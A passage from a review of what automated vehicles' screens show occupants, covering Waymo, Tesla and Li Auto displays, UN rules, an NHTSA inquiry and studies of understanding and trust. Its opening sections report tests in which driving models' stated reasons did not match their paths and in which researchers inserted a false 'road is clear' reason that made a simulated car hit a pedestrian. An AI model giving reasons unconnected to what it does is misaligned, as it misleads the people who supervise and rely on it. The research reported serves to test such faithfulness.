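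In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) call Alpamayo 1.5's reasons "strongly causal". They inserted reasons into the model while it drove in a simulator. On an empty road, inserting the claim that there was a car ahead reduced the distance it covered in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres. Effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker, probably because the released version, unlike 1.5, was not trained with reinforcement learning. The two teams' results agree more than their conclusions do, since both found that the meaning of the reasons matters more for Alpamayo 1.5 than for the other models they tested.

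In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, ORION's reasons matched its driving, with agreement of 74–100% depending on the situation. But shuffling the words of a reason that made the car slow down into nonsense had almost the same effect as the original, and repeating the single word "depicts" slowed the car about twice as much. An occupant comparing ORION's reasons with its movements would have found them trustworthy, although their meaning had little to do with the car's path.

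When a model's stated reasons influence its driving, a false reason can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false reason, that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model wrote its own reasons. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. The simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text, so the effect may be smaller on real roads.

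### Checking reasons against the scene and the path

Even a reason that influences the path can be wrong about the street. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't follow them, which leaves 74 pairs, about half of the total, with a reliable reason that the path followed. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share could be higher in ordinary driving. Of the reasons for keeping to the lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes.

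Manalu and colleagues report a worse result for direction. When Alpamayo 1.5 generated text describing a move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. However, Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's starting position. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up further right. Yu and colleagues warn about this problem and measure the path against the lane instead. Some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions may therefore be normal driving on a curved road.

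A mismatch between a car's stated reason and its path can be a useful warning that the path is unsafe. In the cases with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built software to detect mismatches automatically, and a car could use it to withhold a reason that its path contradicts. But the software often raised false alarms, and it can't detect when a reason matches the path but didn't influence it.

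### Uses of an unfaithful display

Arguably, occupants don't need a faithful display. If a driver has overlooked a cyclist, a box around the cyclist is useful whichever network produced it, and a separate network might detect the cyclist more reliably than the driving model's own side branch. Passengers may also trust the car more with a display, as those in Kim, Yeo and colleagues' real rides did.

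This is a good argument for showing the surroundings, but not for judging the driving by the display. A supervising driver can't assume from the box that the car will give way, so it is no reason to delay braking. A passenger may feel safer because a separate network detects every cyclist, but that doesn't show whether the driving model detects them too. People easily judge the driving by the display, as the 2023 Ulm participants did when on-screen predictions led them to rate a human driver's steering more highly.

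After a crash, if the screen showed the cyclist or the model wrote "slow down for the cyclist", an investigator knows only that some part of the software had detected her. To find out whether she affected the vehicle's path, the investigator would have to rerun the driving model on the recorded images with her removed.

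## What vehicles on the road show, and what regulations require

Companies publish little about whether their screens match the software that steers, but their manuals and announcements describe what the screens show. Most of what they show is simpler than what participants saw in the experiments. Waymo and Tesla describe showing detected objects and a planned path, but neither describes showing other road users' predicted movements or a graded indicator of the system's confidence.

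### Waymo's passenger screens

Waymo runs a taxi service without drivers, so everyone on board is a passenger. The fullest account of the cars' screen is Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Waymo's design head, Ryan Powell, from the first months of the paid service in Arizona. The screen then showed the road and crossings, with the car's planned path in green. Nearby vehicles were flat blue rectangles, and buildings were dim so that they didn't distract from the traffic.

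Waymo drew pedestrians and cyclists in much more detail, using the lidar points themselves, because riders liked to see arms and legs moving. Wheelchairs and crutches were visible too. The display underlined cyclists in blue and pedestrians in white, so a passenger could notice if the car had mistaken a cyclist for a pedestrian. Jansen and colleagues' display would hide that mistake because it uses the same red for both.

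The designers had also tried showing other vehicles as lidar points. But a laser reflects only off the sides that face it, so the vehicles looked half-finished, "almost like an error". The team worried that riders would doubt the technology and switched to rectangles. That seems reasonable, since a half-drawn van doesn't mean the system has made a mistake. But Waymo wanted the screen to reassure riders, and a designer with that aim has the same reason to hide a real mistake, which a supervising driver would want to see.

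On-screen messages explained the car's behaviour, such as why it had stopped or that it was waiting for pedestrians to clear before a turn. If the car braked suddenly for something the passenger couldn't see, a sound drew attention to the explanation. Google Design doesn't describe any paths or icons showing what other people were about to do, or any sign that the car was uncertain.

In a slide presentation several years later, Waymo (2024) still invited riders to follow the car's route and "what the Waymo Driver sees". The Waymo Driver is the company's driving system.

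On 29 July 2026, Waymo announced a new interface for the Ojai, a vehicle designed for ride-hailing. The company's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) calls the interface the first major design update in years. The Ojai has three screens, and their content depends on which seats people occupy. A lone rider in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other two screens may show a simple trip status or a media player. A setting called Calm Mode dims the rider's screen and leaves only minimal trip information.

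The announcement mentions ride information, music and cabin controls, but not detected objects, predictions, the planned path or confidence. Waymo evidently didn't consider the view of the street worth advertising, though the Ojai may still draw it, since a short announcement may well leave out a familiar feature. Waymo also now offers passengers a way to ride with almost no information, which doesn't make the ride less safe because they have no driving task.

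### Tesla's picture for supervising drivers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, which makes it Level 2 in SAE International's terms. Tesla's Model 3 manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a touchscreen picture of the roadway and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs, which the driver can enlarge to full screen. On a support page with the same title, Tesla adds that a blue line shows the driving path. When the traffic ahead slows down, blue arrows appear in the lane, so the display marks at least this kind of braking, which a path line alone would not.

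The display highlights some objects, which the manual describes as the priorities that the system is "actively controlling for" at that moment. A highlight indicates that a particular cyclist, for example, is affecting the driving now, not just that the system has detected one. This makes it closer to what a masking test measures than to a bounding box. But the manual doesn't explain how the software picks these objects, so a driver can't know whether the highlight comes from the path computation or from a separate rule, such as "nearest object in the lane".

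The manual also warns that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data that may not appear in it. A Model S manual that Tesla had online in 2025 included the same warning. This makes it hard to use the picture to check what the system has detected. If a cyclist is missing from the screen, the driver has to assume that the system has failed to detect the cyclist.

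The Model 3 manual also warns drivers never to predict where the system will stop or continue through an intersection, but a blue line displayed on the road ahead encourages them to do so. The line can still help a driver notice a bad plan, but a line that looks right is no reason to move a foot away from the brake.

The only signs of doubt the manual describes are alerts. It describes no gradual indicator, such as a bar that falls as the cameras' view gets worse. If the car detects a blocked camera, the touchscreen displays a message, and the system may drive less well or become unavailable. If the system can't steer, a chime sounds and the screen displays "Self-Driving is Aborting". In the older Model S manual, this message is "Take over immediately", which is clearer about what the driver has to do.

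### Camera pictures in the Cybercab

The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), dated 4 September, describes a touchscreen that shows the trip's progress and arrival time and offers climate controls and entertainment. Its description of the ride doesn't mention a display of detected objects or the car's planned path. Passengers can call a support agent or ask the car to pull over.

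The car also has no mirrors, inside or out, so passengers could not easily see what was behind them. IT之家's *坐无后视镜的特斯拉Cybercab心里发慌？* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the screen showed camera views only on arrival, when it displayed the left, rear and right views side by side with a reminder to get out safely. A rider had asked for the views during the trip because they would make him feel safer, and a Tesla engineer replied that the feature was in development.

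Victor (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Engenheiro da Tesla revela que Grok programou câmera traseira do Cybercab*, that passengers in Austin could now see live rear-camera video in a strip at the top of the screen. They can tap it for other cameras or swipe it away. A new quiet mode darkens the whole screen.

A clear camera picture shows a cyclist coming up from behind even if the car hasn't detected her. This arguably makes it the better display for passengers getting out, since opening a door is one of the few things they can still do that could hurt someone. During the ride, the same picture may be reassuring, but it can't show whether the car has detected a van behind it.

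### Li Auto's view of its model

Li Auto went further than either company in showing the model itself. In early 2025, its version 7.0 software added a view that shows the supervising driver what the driving models are doing. One part lays a heat map over the camera image to mark what the system is attending to. Another draws several candidate paths from the end-to-end model as they change. The third displays text from a vision-language model, describing the scene and suggesting what to do.

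The heat map is a saliency display, and the candidate paths show the plan. Neither shows where other road users will go. The heat map's colours show the model's level of attention, so a pedestrian in bright red may have been detected with high or low confidence. Several paths fanning out at a junction might suggest uncertainty about which one to take, but they would only amount to an uncertainty display if the driver could also see how likely each path was.

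The doubts about attention maps and written reasons apply here too, especially as the text may come from a different model than the path.

| Display | Who sees it | Detection | Prediction | Plan | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, as Google Design described it | Passenger | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | None described | Green path, messages with reasons | None described |
| Waymo's Ojai announcement | Passenger | None described | None described | Trip status only | None described |
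| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Supervising driver | Objects, some highlighted | None described | Blue line, arrows for slowing | On/off alerts |
| Tesla Cybercab | Passenger | Camera pictures only | None described | Trip progress only | None described |
| Li Auto's model view | Supervising driver | Heat map of attention | None | Candidate paths | No graded figure |

None of the displays in the table, as described, gives the occupant a graded measure of confidence like the bars, heartbeats and colour scales used in the experiments. One good reason for caution is that detectors are poorly calibrated in bad weather. Another possible reason is commercial, since riders may not like seeing their taxi's confidence drop.

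### What the UN regulations require

Existing rules require a vehicle to tell the occupant who is driving and whether the occupant has to act, but not to show what it has detected.

The main regulations are UN regulations under a 1958 agreement, and European countries, Japan and others apply them. The United States and China are not parties to the agreement, so these regulations don't govern Waymo or Tesla in the United States, or Li Auto in China.

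UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature in which the car drives itself on motorways and the person has to take over on request. The car must show that the system is active with a dedicated symbol, such as a steering wheel with the letter "A", and with a sign that the driver can easily notice in peripheral vision. It must also indicate failures. A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, then has to follow a sequence:

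1. A visual signal appears together with a sound, a vibration or both.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning escalates, and it includes vibration or another signal the driver can feel unless the car is standing still.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

Regulation 157 also requires the system to detect fog and other conditions that shorten the sensors' range, and to compensate, for example by slowing down, not switching on or handing back control. The driver may therefore learn that fog is affecting the sensors only through a lower speed or a takeover request. A manufacturer could add something like Kunze's light strip to prepare the driver earlier, but doesn't have to.

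A car could meet these requirements with a symbol, a few warning signals and an otherwise blank screen. It wouldn't have to show the lorry ahead, its planned path around a slower car or any estimate of its uncertainty.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible, which corresponds to Level 2. Its main purpose is to keep the driver attentive. The system must monitor the driver and escalate its warnings if they look away for too long. It must also keep the driver informed of its status and any need to intervene. Manufacturers must not describe the system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do. Here too, a general display of detected objects is optional, although a supervising driver could make more use of one than any other occupant.

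Rules for vehicles that need no driver are still pending. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved two parallel drafts for automated driving systems in general and sent them to its parent body for a vote in June. One draft falls under the 1958 agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement that the United States and China have joined. A regulation under the 1958 agreement takes effect about six months after adoption, so even if adopted in June, the new one could not apply before 2027. The drafts rely on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's evidence-based argument that the system is safe, and they mostly set goals instead of prescribing designs.

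The duties in Regulations 157 and 171 would matter little to robotaxi passengers, because the car is always driving and nobody will ask them to take over. The company largely decides what the car's screens show them of the street.

### The US inquiry into poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can investigate a vehicle for a safety defect even if no rule prescribes a particular display. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into crashes of Teslas using FSD in poor visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. In its summary, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras, and that an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes an inquiry or pushes for a recall.

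The alleged defect is a failure to warn the driver. FSD has a function, which the regulator calls degradation detection, that should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough. NHTSA (2026) says the analysis focuses on whether this function can detect the problem and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond".

Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and says NHTSA found that the function fails to warn drivers. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA refers more cautiously to a "potential failure" and asks for more information on the system's capabilities, design and testing.

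The inquiry covers two faults that could lead to the same crash. The software may fail to detect that glare has blinded a camera, in which case changing the warning's colour or sound won't help because no warning appears. It may also detect the problem but give a warning that is too late or too weak. According to 快科技, the inquiry includes Tesla's 2024 decision to change the alert for degraded cameras from red to yellow and remove its sound.

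There can be good reasons for a quieter alert. The experts who tested Kunze's first light strip thought full red was too alarming for a low level of doubt, and drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds whenever the sun is low. But drivers see a silent yellow message on a centre screen only if they look at the screen, and Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road. In Kunze's comparison, people took about three times as long to look up when the signal was in the instrument cluster as when they could feel it and see it in their peripheral vision.

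Tesla's detailed picture of the street is no substitute for this alert. If low sun washes out a camera's image and the software finds no car in it, the screen shows an empty lane, just as it would if the lane were empty. A driver wearing sunglasses might see the road well and have no reason to suspect a problem with the camera's image. At 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres a second, so a warning two seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle leaves 56 metres, less than the usual stopping distance.

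A graded display of how well each camera can see would address this problem more directly than a box around every object. But a plain alert would be enough to fix the defect as NHTSA describes it, if it came early enough for the driver to respond.

IT之家 reports that the regulator has also asked Tesla 21 questions about whether the Cybercab complies with federal rules, including whether it has mirrors and how its rear camera meets the standard. US rules require new cars to have a camera that shows the area behind them when reversing, but a car can meet that requirement without showing anything its software has detected.

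### Passengers who cannot see the screen

Blind passengers can't use these pictures, though they may be among the people with the most to gain from a car that needs no driver. Waymo has worked on non-visual cues since its early service. Google Design describes optional voice feedback that helps a rider find the start button and announces when the car is crossing certain intersections. Waymo was also experimenting with letting riders honk the horn from the app to find the car. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* now mention directions to the car or destination by sight, sound and vibration. Waymo (2026) lists braille and compatibility with screen readers, which read text aloud, among the Ojai's features.

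These features mostly help people find the car, start the ride and know where they are, but they don't replace the on-screen picture of the street. According to the FAQs, riders may notice more sudden braking than they are used to. When the car brakes, a sighted passenger can see a cyclist on the screen, or a message that the car is waiting for pedestrians, but a blind passenger needs to hear the reason.

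Waymo's Ojai has a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, which riders can ask about their journey or tell to request a stop. Waymo keeps it separate from the driving system, and it has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't look up why the car has just braked. Any specific reason it gave would be a guess, with even less connection to the driving than the reasons that driving models generate. The on-screen messages that Waymo already uses to explain stops would be a better source, and the car could read them aloud.

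Speech can't convey everything the screen shows. A passenger can see eight pedestrians and a planned path at a glance, but a voice has to name them one after another, and at 50 km/h the car travels 28 metres during a two-second sentence. A spoken display therefore has to be much more selective, and probably has to concentrate on events a passenger can feel, such as a hard stop or a swerve. The same applies for sighted passengers who are asleep or have switched the screen to Calm Mode. Deaf passengers need sounds shown visually, and Waymo's early design did this by pairing every sound with a message on the screen.

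## Whether displays improve understanding

Researchers use "understanding" to mean three things: feeling informed, knowing what is happening on the road, and being able to predict what the vehicle will do or where it will fail. A display can improve one of these without changing the others.

Suppose a car is approaching a woman waiting at the kerb. A passenger feels informed if he says he understands why the car is behaving as it is. He knows the situation if he can say, without looking, that a woman on the right wants to cross. He can predict what the car will do if he correctly says it will stop before the crossing. An experimenter can check his answers about the woman and the stop, but has to take his word for how informed he feels.

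### Questions about a frozen scene

Rating scales such as SART and Körber's items on understandability record how informed people feel. SAGAT, the test with a frozen simulation, checks what they know. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, adapted it for an online study by cutting each video of a simulated ride in two. Participants watched the first part, answered one question for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and then watched the rest. In the practice video, the car hesitates to turn right because of a pedestrian, and the questions were roughly these:

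| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which road user was in front of the car? | A pedestrian |
| Comprehension | What drew your attention? | The pedestrian's intention to cross |
| Projection | What would need your attention if the video continued? | The car might hit the pedestrian |

People chose from a list that included "I don't know". With six videos and one point per question, the highest score was 18.

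The questions have some weaknesses. The comprehension question is about people's own attention, which is an odd thing to mark as right or wrong. The projection question is about danger, so someone could answer it correctly without knowing whether the car was about to stop. After the first video, participants also knew what kind of questions to expect and could look for the answers, which a passenger in a real car has no reason to do.

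The 340 participants, all with US driving licences, were split into seven groups. One group got no explanations. The others read captions with one, two or three levels of information, and half of these groups also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. In a scene where a pedestrian runs out from behind a bus, the shortest caption was "Running pedestrian detected". The next added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the longest also gave a 90% risk of hitting them. A display of detections and predictions would show the first two pieces of information.

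All three versions led to higher SAGAT scores than no explanation. The differences were large, with explanations accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The voice helped a little (p = 0.040), but the three versions did not differ significantly from one another.

This was a test of knowledge, but the captions may have given away some of the answers. Someone who has just read "Running pedestrian detected" can pick "pedestrian" from a list without noticing one in the video. However, the longer captions gave away more and didn't raise scores further. Perhaps people who knew about the pedestrian could work out the rest, and Avetisyan and colleagues suggest something similar. Participants who saw the middle version trusted the car most, although they knew no more about the scene than the other groups with captions.

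### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

A planned path shows what the car is about to do, while a highlight on a pedestrian can show why. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these two kinds of information in spoken form. In the study, 64 students drove a simulated car for about half an hour, but the car braked by itself when something suddenly got in the way. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", a third both in one sentence, and the fourth nothing.

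The experiment measured only how drivers felt, what they thought of the car and how they drove, although the paper's subtitle mentions driver understanding. Nobody checked whether the drivers knew why the car had braked or when it would brake again. Avetisyan and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that "why" information improved understanding.

Drivers who heard the reason for braking rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable than those who didn't. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 for those who heard both the announcement and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing the announcement alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. That's plausible, but running over the edge was the only one of six driving measures that differed.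 The published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests.

The result for drivers' feelings is harder to use. Koo and colleagues conclude that hearing both messages made drivers the most anxious. They say higher scores on their scale mean more positive feelings, yet they report 15.57 as the least positive result and 11.75 as the most positive. If their description of the scale is right, the drivers who heard both messages felt better.

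### Predicting the car's next action

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) tested prediction by asking 101 people in the United Kingdom what a self-driving car would do next. They first studied 24 traffic scenes, each drawn as a series of still images, in which the car turned left or merged. Traffic kept to the right and followed some invented road signs so that participants could not rely on their own driving experience.

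Each group saw the same scenes with a different type of caption. "What" captions described the car's action, for example "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". This was meant to leave out the reason, though avoiding a collision sounds like one. "Why" captions gave the reason. "Why not" captions explained why the car hadn't done something else, such as continuing along the main road when another vehicle pulled out of a side road. "What if" captions described what would happen if the car took some action.

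The captions then disappeared, and everyone took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Ten asked for the car's next action, ten asked who had broken a traffic rule, and ten asked which statement best fitted a scene. Guessing would give a score of about 7.5. Participants also rated how good the explanations had been:

| Caption | People | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of the explanations (1–5) |
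|---|---|---|---|
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

In Omeiza's study, the "why not" group did best on the quiz, but the "why" group rated its explanations significantly higher. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and quiz scores was weak (0.19, p = 0.051).

On the ten questions about the car's next action, the "why not" group scored significantly higher than each of the other groups. This is good evidence that an explanation can teach people to predict a vehicle's actions, because participants had to apply what they had learned to scenes without captions. It doesn't show how much captions help compared with having none, because every group saw captions.

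The "why not" captions for collisions and near misses also stated the relevant traffic rule emphatically, which could have helped with a quiz that was partly about rules. But in scenes with emergency vehicles, the "why" and "why not" captions differed only in wording, and the "why not" group still did better (p < 0.001). The contrast with what the car could have done may therefore have helped in itself. With 24 people, though, the "why not" group may simply have had more good test-takers.

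The abstract of *Why Not Explain?*, the conference paper on this experiment, states the result more broadly, reporting that explanations with "causal attributions" improved performance and understanding. But Omeiza counts "what if" captions as causal, and the group that read them had the lowest score. The advantage came mainly from the "why not" captions.

Better understanding didn't bring more trust. Most aspects of trust fell after the scenes, with no significant differences between the groups. The change in trust was unrelated to quiz scores (a correlation of 0.04). The scenes included crashes involving the self-driving car, so someone who understood them well had some reason to trust the car less.

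A display could show "why not" in a drawing by ending the planned path at the crossing, continuing it faintly on the other side and highlighting the woman in the way. The captions were only text, so this drawing would need its own test.

### Eye tracking with three displays

*From Black Box to Transparency* (2025) tested graphics and measured where people looked. In a driving simulator, 29 people each took three automated rides of about three minutes. One ride gave no information about the automation. Another showed the speed and navigation on a centre screen. The third added a dashed blue path on the windshield and showed lidar points, camera views and semantic segmentation on the centre screen.

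Participants rated four statements about whether the system helped them, whether its functions were useful, whether it was difficult to use and how much effort it took to understand. None of the statements tested what participants knew about the street or the car, and none mentioned trust, although the paper's title does.

It's also unclear which display did best. In the results section, people rated the plain screen most helpful, at an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the detailed display and 3.1 for no information. But the detailed display is ranked first in the abstract and discussion. According to the discussion, the effort of understanding the prompts didn't differ significantly, while according to the conclusion, mental load was substantially higher with the detailed display.

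The eye-tracking results don't establish whether the detailed display improved understanding. Pupils were narrower with it than with the plain screen, which the paper interprets as a sign of less mental effort. But pupils also narrow in brighter light, and the detailed display added bright graphics. Where people look is a better measure because it can show that someone never looked at a pedestrian, but it can't show whether someone who did look understood that the car would stop for her. More than half of the participants never touched the brake, and braking didn't differ significantly between the displays.

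### How much detail to show

Much of the research on detail measures what people like. Participants in *Is less really more?*, a study of head-up displays, preferred more information. *Effects of Interface Complexity of Head-up Display on Drivers' Driving Performance*, by Li, Wang and Zhang, tested five levels of complexity and found that satisfaction and perceived effectiveness were highest in the middle of the range. *Balancing transparency and control*, by Peintner, Manger and colleagues (2025), also used "user perception" as the outcome in its study of explanation detail. Such ratings are useful to a manufacturer, but Omeiza's quiz gives reason to doubt that they reflect what people learn.

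Other results give some support for showing more information. Brandt et al. (2024), in *Transparent internal human machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, had people evaluate displays online as if they were shuttle passengers. Participants' understanding differed significantly between displays that gave different information about the vehicle's "perception" and "reasoning". *Design of head up display interfaces for automated vehicles* compared four displays with 30 people in a simulator. Information that helped with situation awareness also contributed to better driving, while a larger field of view made no clear difference to driving or mental load.

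Displays can also reduce understanding. In *Little Road Driving HUD* (2021), Rebecca Currano and colleagues showed 298 people online videos of two driving scenes, with or without graphics on an augmented-reality head-up display. Situation awareness was lower with the graphics, and lower in the more complex scene. The effect of the display's complexity also varied with the scene and people's driving style, so a display that suits a cautious driver on an empty road may not suit a different driver on a busy street.

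The evidence that detail increases mental workload is weaker than the literature suggests. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites Koo's experiment for the claim that explanations can overload drivers, and Avetisyan's paper cites it as finding that workload was greatest when drivers heard both messages. Koo and colleagues did not measure workload and only suggested overload as an explanation for their results.

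Avetisyan and colleagues measured higher workload with the middle version of their captions than with the shortest version or none. The longest captions did not increase workload significantly, even though they contained everything in the middle version and more. The researchers suggest that people with the middle version were actively interpreting the scene, but this doesn't explain why people with the longest captions reported less effort. The increase in workload from predicted paths and icons in the busy streets of Ulm is better evidence, because those graphics also made the scene look much more cluttered.

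What a display explains therefore seems to matter more than how much it shows. SAGAT scores were about the same with a short caption naming the pedestrian as with a caption giving three levels of information. In Omeiza's quiz, people who read "why not" captions scored higher than those who read "what if" captions. A designer could start by showing the object the car is reacting to and where the car will stop, then add more detail only if it helps people answer more questions correctly. Extra detail also makes the vehicle's detection errors more likely to appear on the display.

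### Naming every object without knowing when the car will stop

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h towards a crossing. Its screen shows a woman at the kerb, a cyclist, a parked van and a car behind. If an experimenter froze the ride, the passenger could name all four and say where they were, but he couldn't say whether or when the taxi would stop. It might give way to the woman, or it might drive on because it predicts that she will stay on the pavement.

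The passenger would get full marks for perception on SAGAT and would probably rate himself as well informed. This may be enough if he only wants to know that the car has detected the woman. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that users care more about the current scene and the reason for the car's action than about what the car would do in other circumstances. But a passenger holding a hot drink would also like to know about the next stop, and showing him more objects won't help with that.

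A planned path that ends at the stopping point would warn passengers before they feel the car brake, if the path is long enough. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², a car needs about 48 metres and seven seconds to stop from 50 km/h. The blue path in *From Black Box to Transparency* extended only 10 metres ahead, so its end would reach the stopping point after the car had been braking for nearly four seconds, and the passenger would already have felt it. From 20 km/h, the car could stop in about 8 metres, so the same path would be long enough.

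The passenger could also ask the car to explain its actions. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested this with a general vision-language model and pictures of five traffic scenes. The model seemed to explain the car's actions correctly when the questions were straightforward, but it failed on trick questions, such as why the car was turning left when it was turning right. A passenger who has misunderstood the situation may ask such a question sincerely and need the answer to correct him.

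A passenger, who doesn't have to supervise the car, only needs the screen to show where it will stop. A supervising driver also needs to know when the car is likely to make a mistake. If the planner has missed a pedestrian at the crossing, the displayed path will run straight across it, and the driver has to notice this and brake. It would help the driver to know beforehand that the car often misses people standing between parked vehicles, but a display of the current street doesn't show this.

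Few experiments have tested this kind of knowledge. Exceptions include Beller's experiment with the confused face and the first Ulm study, in which people estimated the car's detection range. Even for ordinary stops, researchers tend to ask for opinions. In the 2023 Ulm experiment, participants rated how clear the car's next action was, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict it.

An experimenter could stop the film three seconds before the car brakes, ask viewers whether and where it will stop, and compare their answers with what the car does. Some scenes should include a planning mistake, so that viewers can't score well just by repeating what the display shows. Asking the same questions later with the display off would show whether viewers had learned how the car drives or had only been reading the screen.

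## Whether displays make trust more accurate

A supervising driver who knows that their car often misses people between parked vehicles can relax on the motorway and watch the car closely in a narrow street. This is calibrated trust, one of the main reasons researchers give for showing occupants what the software detects, predicts and plans. But most of the experiments measured only whether trust went up or down.

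### From the display to trust

The argument that displays calibrate trust depends on three steps, each of which can fail: the display shows what the vehicle can do, the occupant reads it correctly, and the occupant's trust moves towards the level the vehicle's performance justifies. When all three work, a driver whose car misses a third of the pedestrians on a busy street sees that the display leaves them uncoloured, and keeps a foot near the brake at crossings.

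A display shows only how the car is handling the current street, and the failures that matter most are rare. Suppose one car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres on average and another every 100,000. On a 10-kilometre ride, even the worse car has a 99% chance of making none, so the two displays will usually look equally good. Small detection errors are much more common and could serve as a warning, but only if cars that make more of them also drive worse. That link is weak if the boxes drawn around detected objects come from a different network than the one that drives the car, or if the manufacturer has smoothed the errors out of the display.

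Occupants can also misread an accurate display. People in the first Ulm study thought uncoloured signposts showed a flaw in the car's recognition. In Woide's fog experiment, some drivers lost trust because the screen showed an empty lane and they could never check whether it was empty.

Even someone who reads the display correctly may adjust their trust too little or too much. Whether their trust should rise or fall also depends on how much they trusted the car to begin with. A display in a mediocre car should lower an enthusiast's trust and might raise a sceptic's, so their average trust could stay the same.

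The best evidence that displays make trust more accurate comes from Kunze's heartbeat experiment, in which the display made trust change in the right direction and at the right time. But the pulse was always correct, so the experiment tested only whether people respond sensibly to a correct signal and left open whether a real vehicle could produce one.

### A good car and a bad car

Higher trust isn't necessarily more accurate, because the same increase can be justified in one car and dangerous in another. Suppose a driver supervises two cars through 100 crossings each. Left alone, the good car would handle 98 safely and the bad car 80. Without a display, the driver can't tell the cars apart. In either car, the driver takes over at 30 crossings, chosen more or less at random, and leaves the car in control at the other 70.

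A car in this example can also have one of three displays. The first plays smooth, reassuring graphics whatever the car has detected. The second shows how good the car is overall. The third shows each pedestrian the car has missed. With the third display, I assume only that the driver of the bad car prevents 16 of its 20 failures and takes over needlessly at five other crossings.

| Display | Good car left in control | Bad car left in control | Bad car's failures that the driver doesn't prevent |
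|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 14 |
| Reassuring graphics | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Overall quality | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Each missed pedestrian | 92 | 79 | 4 |

All three displays raise reliance by about 20 crossings in the good car, but the reassuring graphics lead to four more failures than no display in the bad car. An experimenter who tests only the good car may therefore conclude that the displays are equally useful.

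Lower reliance on the bad car doesn't prove that trust has become more accurate either. The display of overall quality cuts reliance from 70 crossings to 45, but 44 of the driver's 55 takeovers are unnecessary. The display of missed pedestrians raises reliance to 79 crossings and still prevents most of the failures, because the driver takes over at the right crossings. An experimenter therefore has to know both how good each car is and when people took over.

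In their 2023 paper on predicted paths, the Ulm researchers say that calibration can be tested only by comparing vehicles of different capability. Neither of their experiments on the planned path did this, so the decrease in trust in 2022 and the increase in 2023 could each have made trust more or less accurate. Beller's experiment with the confused face is one of the few that made such a comparison, by varying the automation's reliability.

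Passengers can't take over the driving, so for them reliance mostly means riding again. To test whether a display makes their trust more accurate, an experiment could give people rides in a taxi that drives well and one that drives badly, with and without the display, and count how many book a second ride in each case. If the display increases bookings equally for both taxis, it raises trust without helping passengers tell the good taxi from the bad one.

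### The inference to overtrust

Some researchers have tried to judge the accuracy of trust without a second vehicle. In the 2022 Ulm experiment, people who saw the predictions rated the car's recognition of pedestrians more than a point lower than people who didn't. The researchers took this as a sign that people overtrust automated vehicles when they can't see how the software works.

The lower ratings from people who saw the predictions may have been more accurate, since the network did make visible mistakes. But the ratings alone can't show this, because nobody established what rating the car deserved. If it deserved about the rating given by people who didn't see the predictions, the display made the others too pessimistic. The display also lowered ratings of unrelated abilities, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had only corrected people's opinions.

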